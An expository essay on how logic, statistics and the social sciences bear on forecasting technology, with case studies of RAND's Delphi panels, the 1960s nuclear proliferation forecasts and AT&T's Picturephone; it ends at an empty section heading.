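# Logic, Statistics and the Social Sciences in Forecasting Advanced Technology

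## The question and the people who dispute it

Technological forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, by when, and what will change once people have it. Forecasters rely mostly on argument, probability estimates and trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. For example, a forecaster might use the last thirty years of solar panel prices to project the next ten. Many forecasters now apply these tools to artificial intelligence (AI) and to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics, many of them sociologists, historians and anthropologists, argue that no such forecast is credible without knowledge of how people and institutions behave.

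As of 2026, the two sides tend to ask different questions about the same AI systems. "AI 2027" is a scenario, a detailed story of one possible future that may or may not carry a probability. It extended a curve of the length of programming tasks that AI systems can finish, and used it to estimate when an intelligence explosion might begin. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that results when AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked what firms, hospitals and regulators would do with such systems. They expected diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use after its invention, to take decades. A hospital, for example, may own a scan-reading program for years before its doctors rely on it.

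Other critics distrust forecasting altogether. Hogan, Laser and Ongweso (2026), in *Predictions*, a collection of short speculative texts by social scientists, humanities scholars and artists, find "uncritical determinism" at the core of the word "prediction". They describe the prediction tools of AI companies as pattern-matching that breaks down in a complex and changing world. Much of this criticism concerns products that predict markets or customer behavior. Faults in such products are weak evidence about whether a trend in AI ability will continue, which is one reason to separate the questions in dispute before judging them.

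### Accuracy, reach and authority

People on both sides often treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether logic and statistics give accurate forecasts, which anyone can study by collecting old forecasts and counting how many were right. Mullins, of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, set out to check at least 400 forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead, and to test whether method, time frame or subject was associated with success.

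Can logic and statistics answer every question that matters? A trend in computing speed may hold for twenty years without showing who will lose work or which government will ban the resulting products. Maccarini (2023), in *Imagine predict or perform*, complains that forecasters often treat science and technology as if they developed separately from society and its unpredictability.

Another question is whether forecasts made by a narrow group should guide policy. Accuracy does not settle this, because engineers may be right about how much power a dam will produce and still not be the people who should decide what happens to the valley. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have put the question to researchers of existential risk. Marcus Raskin put it in 1977 to the sociologist Daniel Bell and his colleagues, who in Raskin's view assumed that their own ideology would become the ruling one. A group's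 narrowness may also make its forecasts worse. Bacevic, in *What can we (not) know about the future?*, calls the mechanism "epistemic attachment", meaning that the practices governments use to look ahead grow out of the same order whose future officials want to predict. Her cases are the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Covid-19 pandemic.

The disagreement is over which knowledge of society a forecast has to include, not over whether to use numbers or words. Sociologists run surveys, demographers project populations and economic historians reconstruct wages over centuries, while statistical forecasters have to decide what is worth counting and argue about it in prose. Even to forecast a number, such as the world's population in 2000, a forecaster in 1964 needed a view on whether couples would accept birth control.

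### Helmer, Rescher and the RAND panels

Much of the modern argument began at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that advised the American military. Two logicians there, Helmer and Rescher (1959), asked in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* how a field without firm laws could predict anything rationally. In physics, the same reasoning supports both explanation and prediction. The laws of motion and the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon explain the last eclipse and predict the next. Helmer and Rescher argued that this symmetry fails in the inexact sciences. Their examples in the RAND edition of 1960 included engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. If prediction does not need the same reasoning as explanation, a field may predict an outcome without being able to deduce it from a law. For example, a doctor who has seen several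 hundred cases of an illness can often say who will recover. They therefore proposed using expert judgement systematically as evidence, and adding simulation, including games in which experts play the decision-makers.

The comparison with medicine is weak in one respect. A doctor learns within weeks whether she was right and corrects herself with the next patient, but nobody in 1959 could practise forecasting the year 2000 in this way.

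The Delphi method, which Helmer developed with colleagues at RAND, is a procedure for collecting such judgement. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, without learning who gave which answer. The organisers send back the median and spread of the answers, along with reasons some experts gave, and ask everyone to reconsider. After several rounds, the last set of answers serves as the forecast. Because the experts never meet, nobody can prevail through eloquence or rank or has to back down in public.

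In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and divided them into six panels: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds, roughly two months apart.

On one item, the popular use of drugs that change personality, the science panel's first median date was 2050. Gordon and Helmer then reworded the item to make clear that they meant widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, and the median fell to 2000. For the last round, they passed on a minority's objection that research had barely begun and that a negative social reaction would cause delays. Despite this sociological reason to expect a later date, the median moved earlier, to 1983.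 Gordon and Helmer could only guess how much of the new agreement came from the new wording. Even now, the result would be hard to score, because millions of Americans took Valium in the 1970s, but for anxiety, and whether that amounts to a "specific change in personality" is a matter of judgment.

On the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Such agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and it declined quickly for events further in the future. On average, the range was about as long as the time remaining until the median predicted date. For an event with a median date of 2000, which was 36 years away, it ran from 1988 to 2024.

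Some of the predicted dates were good. The space panel expected a global system of communication satellites by 1968, and the middle half of its answers fell between 1967 and 1970. The Intelsat consortium completed one in 1969. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, Bauman (2020) also credits the panels with predicting artificial organs, automatic translation and oral contraception, though American pharmacies were already selling the pill when the panels met.

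The misses are more striking. Gordon and Helmer's summary of 1984 includes a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. Their summary of 2000 includes a landing on Mars, power from fusion reactors, and a universal language that grew out of automated communication. The automation panel's median date for a machine that could read a standard IQ test and score above 150 was 1990, but no machine came close by then. The experts were also sometimes too cautious. Newspapers reproduced at home by remote facsimile appear among the conceivable features of 2100, but people were reading newspapers at home on a screen by the late 1990s.

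The space forecasts probably got their dates wrong more because they neglected politics than because they misjudged the physics. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed closely about the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the firm timetable its members expected to keep. That timetable depended on Congress, which cut the space agency's budget after 1966. A political scientist might have asked who would keep paying once Americans had won the race to the Moon. Gordon and Helmer later wrote that they should have included a panel on international relations.

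For population, however, a simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the experts who considered society. That panel named the acceptance of birth control as a principal factor and forecast 5.1 billion people for 2000, well below a continuation of past growth. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. Starting from the 3.1 billion that the panel assumed for 1963, steady growth of 2 percent a year, close to the rate at the time, gives 3.1 × 1.02³⁷, or about 6.5 billion, an error less than half as large. The panel was right that growth would slow but expected it too soon. It also forecast 8 billion for 2100, and Bauman points out that the population reached that figure about eighty years earlier.

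The study is also relevant to the question of authority. The 82 respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians or logicians, nine social scientists and five writers. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. These details dropped out when the forecasts reached the public. Time's *The Futurists* reported that 82 scientists had agreed on a lunar base and a landing on Mars before 2000, although no round of the space questionnaire drew more than 18 replies.

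### Bell and the Commission on the Year 2000

Daniel Bell came to the same subject from sociology. In 1964 he published "Twelve Modes of Prediction", an essay classifying the ways social scientists try to predict. Soon afterwards he became chairman of the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences was creating. Its members included biologists, psychiatrists, economists and political scientists. In his introduction to their first papers, published in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), Bell wrote that no reliable methods of forecasting existed, even for technology, and that the serious work was to define alternatives from which a society could choose. He was irritated that American governments had "discovered" poverty and air pollution as if nobody had foreseen them.

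Bell thought that social arrangements mattered more than gadgets, and he named four sources of change: technology, the diffusion of existing goods and privileges from the few to the many, structural shifts in society, such as the move from manufacturing to services, and the United States' relations with the rest of the world. He considered the last the hardest to predict. Later he distinguished more sharply between prediction and forecasting, as *Daniel Bell, Social Forecasting, and Science Fiction* (Seeger and Davison-Vecchione, 2023) explains in detail. For Bell, prediction concerns single events, such as who will win an election, where many forces interact and nobody can compute the result. Forecasting concerns slow changes in the framework of a society, such as the move from country to city, and yields an "agenda of questions" that the society will have to face.

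Bell expected a national computer system, with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices, that would supply library services, shopping and billing. He described the service fairly well but underestimated its size, since more than 40 million American households were online by 2000. He also expected the computer to change organisations and intellectual life more than the daily life of the individual, a view that was still defensible in 2000 but has been hard to defend since the smartphone. Forecasts of frameworks are also harder to prove wrong. The one prediction that Bell called certain was that public authorities would face more problems than ever before, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would have refuted it.

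RAND's forecasters and Bell's social scientists overlapped. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and the economist Martin Shubik answered RAND's questionnaires and also worked on the Commission, whose members received Gordon and Helmer's report as background reading. *Predicting the Future of American Society*, a later history, describes the Commission as a key site for the "domestication" of RAND's techniques. Both enterprises were part of a forecasting boom. Rescher, one of the two logicians who had supplied its philosophy, came to judge it severely. His 2023 retrospective, *A Fallen Branch from the Tree of Knowledge*, is subtitled "The Failure of Futurology".

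### Popper's argument

Some critics hold that forecasts of technology fail for a logical reason, whoever makes them. They rely on the philosopher Karl Popper, whose book *The Poverty of Historicism* appeared in 1957. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, follows Popper in defining historicism as an approach to the social sciences whose main aim is historical prediction. Popper had Marxism above all in mind. His argument has five steps.

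1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of historical development can do for history what theoretical physics does for the planets.
5. Therefore historicism, which aimed at such a theory, collapses.

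The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper argues that we cannot know today what we shall discover only tomorrow, because to predict a discovery in full, one would have to make it. One of RAND's respondents raised much the same objection to Gordon and Helmer, commenting that the future depends on "discoveries as yet unmade and inventions as yet uninvented". Gordon and Helmer conceded the point and wrote that they could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs with a study like theirs.

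If the argument is sound, no one can forecast the content of future knowledge, or completely forecast a history that depends on it. But Popper himself allowed conditional predictions in the social sciences, for example that a shortage will follow if a government fixes a price too low. A forecaster may also date an achievement without knowing how anyone will accomplish it, as RAND's panels did for fusion power. The date may be badly wrong, but Popper's argument does not show that it must be. Similarly, chip engineers extrapolated the trend in transistor counts for decades without knowing the manufacturing process of ten years later. And the third premise does not follow from the second where new knowledge has little time to take effect. In 1964, for example, everyone who would be over forty in 2004 had already been born.

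The argument also gives no advantage to the social sciences, because a historian knows as little about future discoveries as an engineer does. Anyone who wants to show that sociology improves a forecast needs another reason, and is most likely to find it in what people do with existing knowledge.

### Kinds of forecast and the evidence they need

That suggests distinguishing capability forecasts from impact forecasts. A capability forecast concerns what a technology will be able to do, such as the RAND panel's date for a machine that passes an IQ test. An impact forecast concerns what a technology will change in work, politics or daily life once people have it. For example, a third of the automation panel expected automation to bring social upheaval. One respondent rejected the premise and wrote that the level of technology had no relation to the level of employment. That is a dispute in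 economics, and better engineering would not have resolved it.

Forecasters also differ in where they start. Someone asked in 1964 about a lunar base could take the inside view and predict from causes specific to the project, such as the thrust of the rockets, the schedule of missions and the mass of the shelters. Or she could take the outside view and predict from how a reference class turned out, meaning a set of past cases that she treats as similar. Spaceflights up to 1964 would have been a small and encouraging class, while costly national projects whose original motive had lapsed would have been a less encouraging one. She can use statistics to find how often the members of a class succeeded, but choosing the class takes judgement and often some knowledge of history.

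A superforecaster is a person with a top record in scored forecasting contests, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so, such as whether a prime minister will still be in office in December. How well superforecasters can predict the next fifty years is a separate question. Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to write down and pass on through practice and personal contact. For example, a technician may be able to get an instrument to work when colleagues with the same manual cannot. A forecaster who considers only blueprints and materials will overlook this kind of knowledge.

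Forecasts can also change what they describe by influencing what people do. A self-fulfilling forecast helps make itself true. *Social Forecasting*, an encyclopedia article, takes the classic example from the sociologist Robert Merton, in which a sound bank fails because depositors hear that it will and withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast helps make itself false. Gordon and Helmer imagined that announcing the United States was about to lose the race to the Moon would drive Americans to redouble their effort.

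One of RAND's panellists thought that this made honest forecasting circular, and Gordon and Helmer answered with a short mathematical argument. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after a forecaster publicly announces that its probability is x. A forecast x₀ is consistent if f(x₀) = x₀. Suppose an epidemic has an 80 percent chance of spreading if there is no public warning, and announcing a probability x changes that chance to f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x. A forecaster who announces 80 percent lowers the chance to 32 percent and is wrong, while one who announces 50 percent is right, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If f falls continuously as x rises, exactly one consistent forecast exists. If f rises, as with the bank, there may be several, and the forecaster's choice among them may help decide whether the bank survives.

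The reply answers the logical worry, but it assumes that the forecaster knows f, which describes how people will react to the news. Finding f is a job for psychologists, sociologists and historians of earlier panics. Gordon and Helmer did not pursue it, because they emphatically denied that publishing their own results might affect the course of history. Three years later, *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967) dealt mainly with how forecasting helps shape society.

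A failed forecast does not by itself support either side. The lunar base counts as evidence only if we know what the forecasters predicted and from what inputs, what happened, what another discipline would have changed, and whether anyone could have known that at the time. The same questions apply to nuclear weapons, solar panels and AI. The last is the hardest to answer fairly, because once the outcome is known it is easy to find a historian who would have predicted it. The best evidence is a document written before the outcome, either a published finding that the forecasters did not use or a dissent like the one about hostile public opinion that RAND's science panel read in 1964 and set aside.

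## How many countries would build nuclear weapons

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. When a reporter asked whether there was still hope for a nuclear test ban treaty, Kennedy replied in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful". He said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which as many as 25 countries had the bomb.

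The number has never reached ten.

| Year | Countries with a bomb or a tested device | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2 | United States (1945), Soviet Union (1949) |
| 1960 | 4 | Britain (1952), France (1960) |
| 1970 | 6 | China (1964), Israel (about 1967) |
| 1980 | 8 | India (1974), South Africa (about 1979) |
| 1990 | 9 | Pakistan (late 1980s) |
| 2000 | 8 | South Africa dismantled its weapons |
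| 2010 | 9 | North Korea (2006) |
| 2020 | 9 | None |
| 2026 | 9 | None |

This count is generous. It includes India from 1974, although the Indian government called that explosion peaceful, and Israel, which has never declared its weapons. It leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet weapons on their soil for a few years after 1991 but could not fire them. Even so, the total in 1975 was seven. (How likely those arsenals are to cause a catastrophe is a separate question, for which experts have offered probabilities.)

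### Who could build one, and who wanted to

Forecasts around 1960 started from what countries were technically able to build. That year the National Planning Association, a private American research body, rated countries' technical and industrial strength and concluded that twelve could each make a few weapons within five years. Yusuf (2009) gives the list in *Predicting Proliferation*, a history of such forecasts. France had already tested a bomb that year, and of the other eleven only China and India ever built one. The Association added two lower tiers of countries that were short of technicians or money. Israel, which had a weapon within seven years, was not in any of the three tiers.

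To predict how many of the countries able to build nuclear weapons would do so, a forecaster needed an assumption about how governments behave. The British politician Denis Healey offered one in 1960, when he wrote that no country had so far resisted the temptation once it had the physical ability. Canada was already a counterexample, because it had chosen not to build a bomb although two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated that it had been able to since about 1957. Healey had in effect drawn his reference class only from countries that had built the bomb, which excluded any that could have built one but decided against it.

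Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's figures to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had sent him a month earlier. McNamara thought that eight more countries might have weapons by 1973, with many others to follow as costs fell. But the memorandum cannot be the only source, because Kennedy had used similar figures in a presidential debate in October 1960. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints his remark that "because of new inventions", 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964.

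McNamara's memorandum also contained information that Kennedy did not pass on. Beside the time each country would need before a first test, McNamara noted how much its government seemed to want the weapon. The table shows the eight countries, apart from France, that he thought could test within about six years. (They differ slightly from the eight he named as possible nuclear powers by 1973, which included Australia and South Africa but not Canada or Italy.)

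| Country | Years to first test | Motivation, as McNamara rated it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Did not build |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built by about 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Stopped its research |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Did not build |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
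| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Did not build |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Did not build |

McNamara's ratings of motivation pointed to China and Israel, with West Germany as a doubtful third, and only China and Israel built a bomb in the next ten years. Someone who read only the years would have expected eight new nuclear powers. Eight countries are a small sample, but he recorded the ratings before anyone knew the outcome.

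Three months after Kennedy spoke, American intelligence analysts made a much better forecast. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a secret estimate, counted the same eight countries as capable and judged that political determination would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. The analysts went through the candidates one at a time, considering Prime Minister Nehru's opposition in India, the depth of Japanese feeling against the weapon, and a recent swing to the left in Italy's elections. They concluded that there would "not be widespread proliferation" over the next ten years. They believed that only China had started a weapons programme, and that Israel would probably try to build a bomb unless outsiders deterred it.

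Beaton and Maddox had published a similar argument in 1962, before Kennedy's warning. They agreed that many countries could build the bomb, but said that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada had held back and would probably continue to.

Forecasters had political knowledge, and it helped them predict how many countries would build nuclear weapons more than which ones. Two of the four countries Beaton and Maddox gave as examples later built the bomb. Beaton changed his mind after China's test, and in 1966 he wrote that there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995. In October 1964 intelligence analysts gave better than even odds that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years, but the Indian test came almost ten years later. They also thought that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided, which Burr (2012), in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's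 Bomb But Not Israel's*, counts as a mistake. A 1975 CIA study named ten more candidates, of which only Pakistan and South Africa later built weapons.

Trend extrapolation, a much cruder method that ignores politics and engineering, would also have beaten Kennedy's figures. Three countries had joined the United States in the nearly 18 years between the first American test and his press conference, or about one every six years. Continuing that rate from four countries in 1963 gives five in 1970 and six in 1975, each one too few. Over a longer period the method fails. It gives about 15 countries by 2026, which is too many because the spread slowed after 1963, and the first four dates could not have shown this.

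### Explanations for the restraint

Rostow (1964), an economic historian working at the State Department, described the decision to build nuclear weapons as a "complex politico-military calculus" in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* and urged the US government to study it country by country. Later scholars disagree about which part of the calculus mattered most.

Yusuf emphasises outside powers, which restrained some countries with security guarantees or threats and helped others with material and technology. The table supports the point about guarantees, since Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany were all under American protection and did not build nuclear weapons. The analysts of 1963 expected German interest in a bomb to rise if Germans began to doubt that protection. But a guarantee was not always enough, since Britain and France built nuclear weapons even though they were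 American allies too.

Others credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Lavoy writes that the spread of nuclear weapons slowed considerably because President Johnson made preventing it a priority. In *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, Potter examines how much the treaty contributed to past decisions to give up nuclear weapons. He complains that people who forecast that one new nuclear state will lead to another often know little of the research on those decisions.

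The political scientist Etel Solingen emphasizes domestic politics, arguing that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment to stay in power have good reason to avoid nuclear weapons, while leaders of closed economies have less to lose. Jacques Hymans argues that few leaders have the mixture of fear and national pride needed to build them. For Maria Rost Rublee, the main cause of restraint is a norm, as governments came to think that a respectable country does not build nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks the weapons had limited appeal to begin with and that efforts to control them had only modest success.

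Sweden is a useful test because several of these explanations make different predictions about it. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), Swedish officers wanted the bomb, and the military ran a covert research programme through the 1950s and 1960s. Sweden had excellent physicists and a large reactor programme. Its neutrality ruled out a formal American guarantee, though some Swedes assumed that the Americans would help anyway. If either ability or the lack of an alliance treaty had been decisive, Sweden would have built the bomb.

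The Social Democrats, who governed throughout, were divided. The party's women's federation came out against the bomb in 1956, and the leadership postponed the decision rather than split the party. The cost also began to worry officers who wanted new aircraft. The CIA analysts noted in 1963 that the government kept announcing that it was close to a decision, "only to procrastinate at the last moment". They thought the outcome would depend largely on how far the weapon spread elsewhere, and that pressure to decide would grow if test ban talks failed. A partial test ban followed within weeks. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and wound down the research over the next few years. Domestic politics seems to explain the delay, and the treaties made it easier for the government to decide against the bomb.

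### Tacit knowledge

Perhaps the bomb was also harder to build than the lists of capable countries implied. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building it depends on its designers' tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi had introduced this idea, remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley had published many papers about it, but physicists elsewhere who wanted to build one in the 1930s generally needed somebody who had already worked on one.

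The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi found the same pattern in the history of the bomb. Some physicists on the wartime American project expected design to be the easy part, yet the laboratory at Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff. Soviet scientists had a detailed description from a spy and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi added that American designers had told them computer programs did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the United States. If such people retired without training successors, they argued, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a government that wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original work.

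Determined governments built nuclear weapons anyway. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably does not stop it. The obstacle can also shrink over time as manufacturers build skills into equipment that anyone can learn to operate. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025) documents an American experiment of the 1960s in which a few young physicists used published sources to produce a credible design, though not a working weapon.

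Tacit knowledge does not explain Kennedy's error well. The countries that held back had some of the best engineers in the world, while China, India, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb from much weaker industrial bases. Allowing for tacit knowledge does not reliably correct forecast dates either. In a report that circulated five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and adding time for tacit knowledge would have made that forecast worse.

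### Politics as a statistical variable

A forecaster can use both history and statistics. In "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation" (2007), the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke analysed yearly data on countries from the Second World War to the 1990s. They built a measure of each country's latent ability to make a weapon, and combined it with variables for security threats, domestic politics and treaty membership. They then examined which countries had weapons programmes and which possessed weapons.

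Jo and Gartzke found that security threats and technical ability helped to predict which countries had nuclear weapons programmes, while security threats, economic strength and domestic politics helped to predict which had the weapons themselves. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, but they found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. The difference between members and non-members is hard to interpret, since a government with no interest in the bomb gives up little by signing.

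*Forecasting nuclear proliferation* (2020), a model posted on a wiki, uses only the time since the first American test. It assumes that the logarithm of the expected number of new nuclear states per year changes linearly over time, so it can capture the slowdown that a constant rate misses. Jo and Gartzke's model can also distinguish Sweden from Pakistan, because it uses historians' findings about which countries started a programme and when. Historians disagree about some of those findings, and Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in "The Perils of Predicting Proliferation" (2009) that such studies depend heavily on contested data. Only ten countries have ever built the bomb, so changing a few dates can greatly affect the results.

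### Whether the warning defeated itself

Kennedy's forecast may have failed because people acted on it. He made it while defending the test-ban talks, and qualified it with "unless we are successful". The partial test ban followed that summer and the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. The forecast was self-defeating if his warning helped to produce these treaties and they limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

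The dates support only part of this story. Nehru had called for a test ban in 1954, and in 1958 Ireland's foreign minister began proposing United Nations resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons. China's actual test in October 1964 prompted the next big American effort. President Johnson then appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, whose members told him that a major effort could halt or slow the spread. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) dates the American-Soviet agreement behind the treaty to 1964–1966.

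Kennedy's deadlines are stronger evidence against the objection. The one he set in 1960 passed at the end of 1964, more than three years before there was a treaty to sign, and there were then five nuclear powers. (His word "capacity" could include several more countries that were able to build a bomb.) When the treaty came into force in March 1970, there were six nuclear powers, not ten. West Germany and Italy ratified it only in 1975, and Japan in 1976. The CIA analysts did not count on a treaty, because they thought the Soviet government would insist on unacceptable terms, but they still forecast little proliferation.

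The treaty therefore doesn't explain most of the gap in 1975, but it is a better explanation for the gap in the decades since. The same analysts predicted that an agreement would inhibit even countries that refused to sign and would strengthen existing opponents of the bomb, which is roughly what happened in Sweden.

Kennedy's forecast is hard to score because of the word "unless". He said what might happen if policy failed, so if policy succeeded, the outcome cannot show whether he was right. McNamara's memorandum, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", had a better format because it covered both cases. Suppose a forecaster in 1963 had put the chance of 15 or more nuclear powers by 1975 at 80 percent without a treaty and 10 percent with one. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome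 is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. There was a treaty and there were seven nuclear powers, so the second forecast scores 0.1², or 0.01. Scoring the first would give 0.8², or 0.64, a heavy penalty for a forecast whose condition was never met.

Leaving the forecast unscored would also let a forecaster excuse any failure, because almost every warning prompts somebody to do something. One safeguard is to set some deadlines too early for a new policy to have taken effect. Another is to ask the forecaster how likely the policy is. If the forecaster above had given a treaty a 50 percent chance, the overall probability of 15 or more nuclear powers would have been 45 percent, and misjudging that chance could have moved the figure anywhere between 10 and 80 percent.

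## The Picturephone and the study of how people use telephones

In April 1964, visitors to the New York World's Fair could use the Picturephone to talk to someone at Disneyland, in California, and see that person's face on a small screen. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, developed the device with Bell Labs, its research arm. The Picturephone's spread depended on whether thousands of customers would choose to rent it, whereas a few governments had decided how far nuclear weapons would spread.

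The engineers' capability forecast was sound, because the device worked. Their impact forecast was much bolder. In *The Picture of the Future*, a special 1969 issue of Bell Labs' magazine, the laboratory's executive vice president, Julius Molnar, predicted that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication "before the turn of the century". He expected fewer trips for shopping and business, less need for dense cities, and perhaps an end to the growth of traffic jams. Gizmodo's *Face-to-Face Telephones on the Way (New York Times, 1968)* reproduces an interview from the year before in which AT&T's chairman was almost as confident, expecting "very considerable use within less than ten years".

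### The forecast and the sales

Commercial service began in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970, with eight companies as customers. TechSpot's *Watch the world's first video conferencing call which took place 50 years* (2020) gives the price as $150 for installation and $160 a month (about $1,057 in 2020 dollars), which included 30 minutes of video. According to BizTech (2017), each additional set cost $50 a month and each additional minute 25 cents. An executive who used it for half an hour on each of 20 working days would have paid $302.50 a month (160 + 570 × 0.25).

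Published accounts of the sales forecast disagree. BizTech quotes AT&T's history, which says the company projected 100,000 sets by 1975. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* gives the same number but applies it to subscribers, while Digital Trends gives 50,000 sets in 25 cities. The average customer rented between three and four sets, so at that rate 100,000 subscribers would have rented 300,000 to 400,000 sets.

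| Date | Sets in use | Sets AT&T expected |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 1971 | 33 | |
| Pittsburgh, March 1972 | 30, among 8 customers | |
| Chicago, March 1972 | 166, among 46 customers | |
| All cities, 1973 (the peak) | 453 | |
| 1975 | | 100,000 (or 50,000) |
| 1980 | | 1,000,000 |
| Mid-1980s | | 3,000,000 |

The figures for March 1972 are the most reliable, because they come from a speech Molnar gave to his department heads, which Utley quotes in *The Perils Of Market Research*. Chicago had another 128 sets on order. The peak of 453 comes from ISPR's *Watch the first (commercial) videoconference, which took place 50 years ago* (2020). It counts sets, so the number of paying customers was probably nearer 100. AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationally in 1973, so nobody can say exactly how many sets a full effort would have placed by 1975. But the number in use would have had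 to grow more than a hundredfold in two years to reach even the lower forecast.

### What Bell Labs measured and what it assumed

The engineers studied people closely, but mainly as operators of a machine. They put the camera just above the screen because viewers were least annoyed when the other person seemed to be looking slightly down. The automatic iris responded only to the middle half of the picture, because ceiling lights at the top and white shirts at the bottom would have caused the wrong exposure. One button let users check their own image, and another replaced it with a pattern of bars if they did not want to be seen, a wish Bell Labs called "a frequent concern of housewives".

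The engineers relied mostly on their own experience to judge whether people would want to be seen at all. Molnar noticed that newcomers worried about how they would look on the other person's screen. He took this as a sign of how hard it is to predict reactions to something new, and expected the self-consciousness to fade. His evidence was that regular users on the line between Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters found that the picture conveyed a great deal, but those users worked for the company that was about to sell the Picturephone. His colleague Irwin Dorros asked readers whether they telephoned the person in the next office or went to see him. But people visit the next office partly because it is close, so the habit is weak evidence that they miss seeing a face when they call a supplier across town.

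AT&T also ran tests. The Early Television Museum's *Bell Systems Picturephones* records that a market research agency interviewed people who had tried the device at the fair and at Disneyland. In February 1969 AT&T placed 41 sets in the offices of Westinghouse, a manufacturer of electrical equipment, and reported that users were enthusiastic. Neither group closely resembled the future customers. Fairgoers had come to see novelties, and Westinghouse employees were not spending their own money. The Westinghouse sets also connected Pittsburgh with New York, whereas the service AT&T launched had no long-distance calls. New York was supposed to be the second launch city, but problems with its telephone network prevented this. *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) reports that in the ceremonial first call, the mayor of Pittsburgh spoke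 to the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, who was about a block away.

An earlier commercial test had gone badly. In 1964 AT&T opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost between $16 and $27. About 70 people used them in the first six months, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service in*. This was the only one of these tests in which people paid for their own calls.

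Michael Noll, an engineer who later did market research at AT&T, blamed the company's managers. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes his view that once top management commits to a product, "market research will be distorted" so that only the positive findings survive. He said AT&T's research had shown that people did not want the device, and that businesses mostly wanted to send graphics. If he was right, hiring an anthropologist would have helped only if managers had been willing to consider the findings. But Noll wrote this two decades later, and the original studies would be better evidence than his memory.

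Believing every discouraging study would not have been a good rule either. Utley also quotes a marketing study commissioned by AT&T, which concluded in autumn 1971 that there was no market for mobile phones "at any price".

### Why customers stayed away

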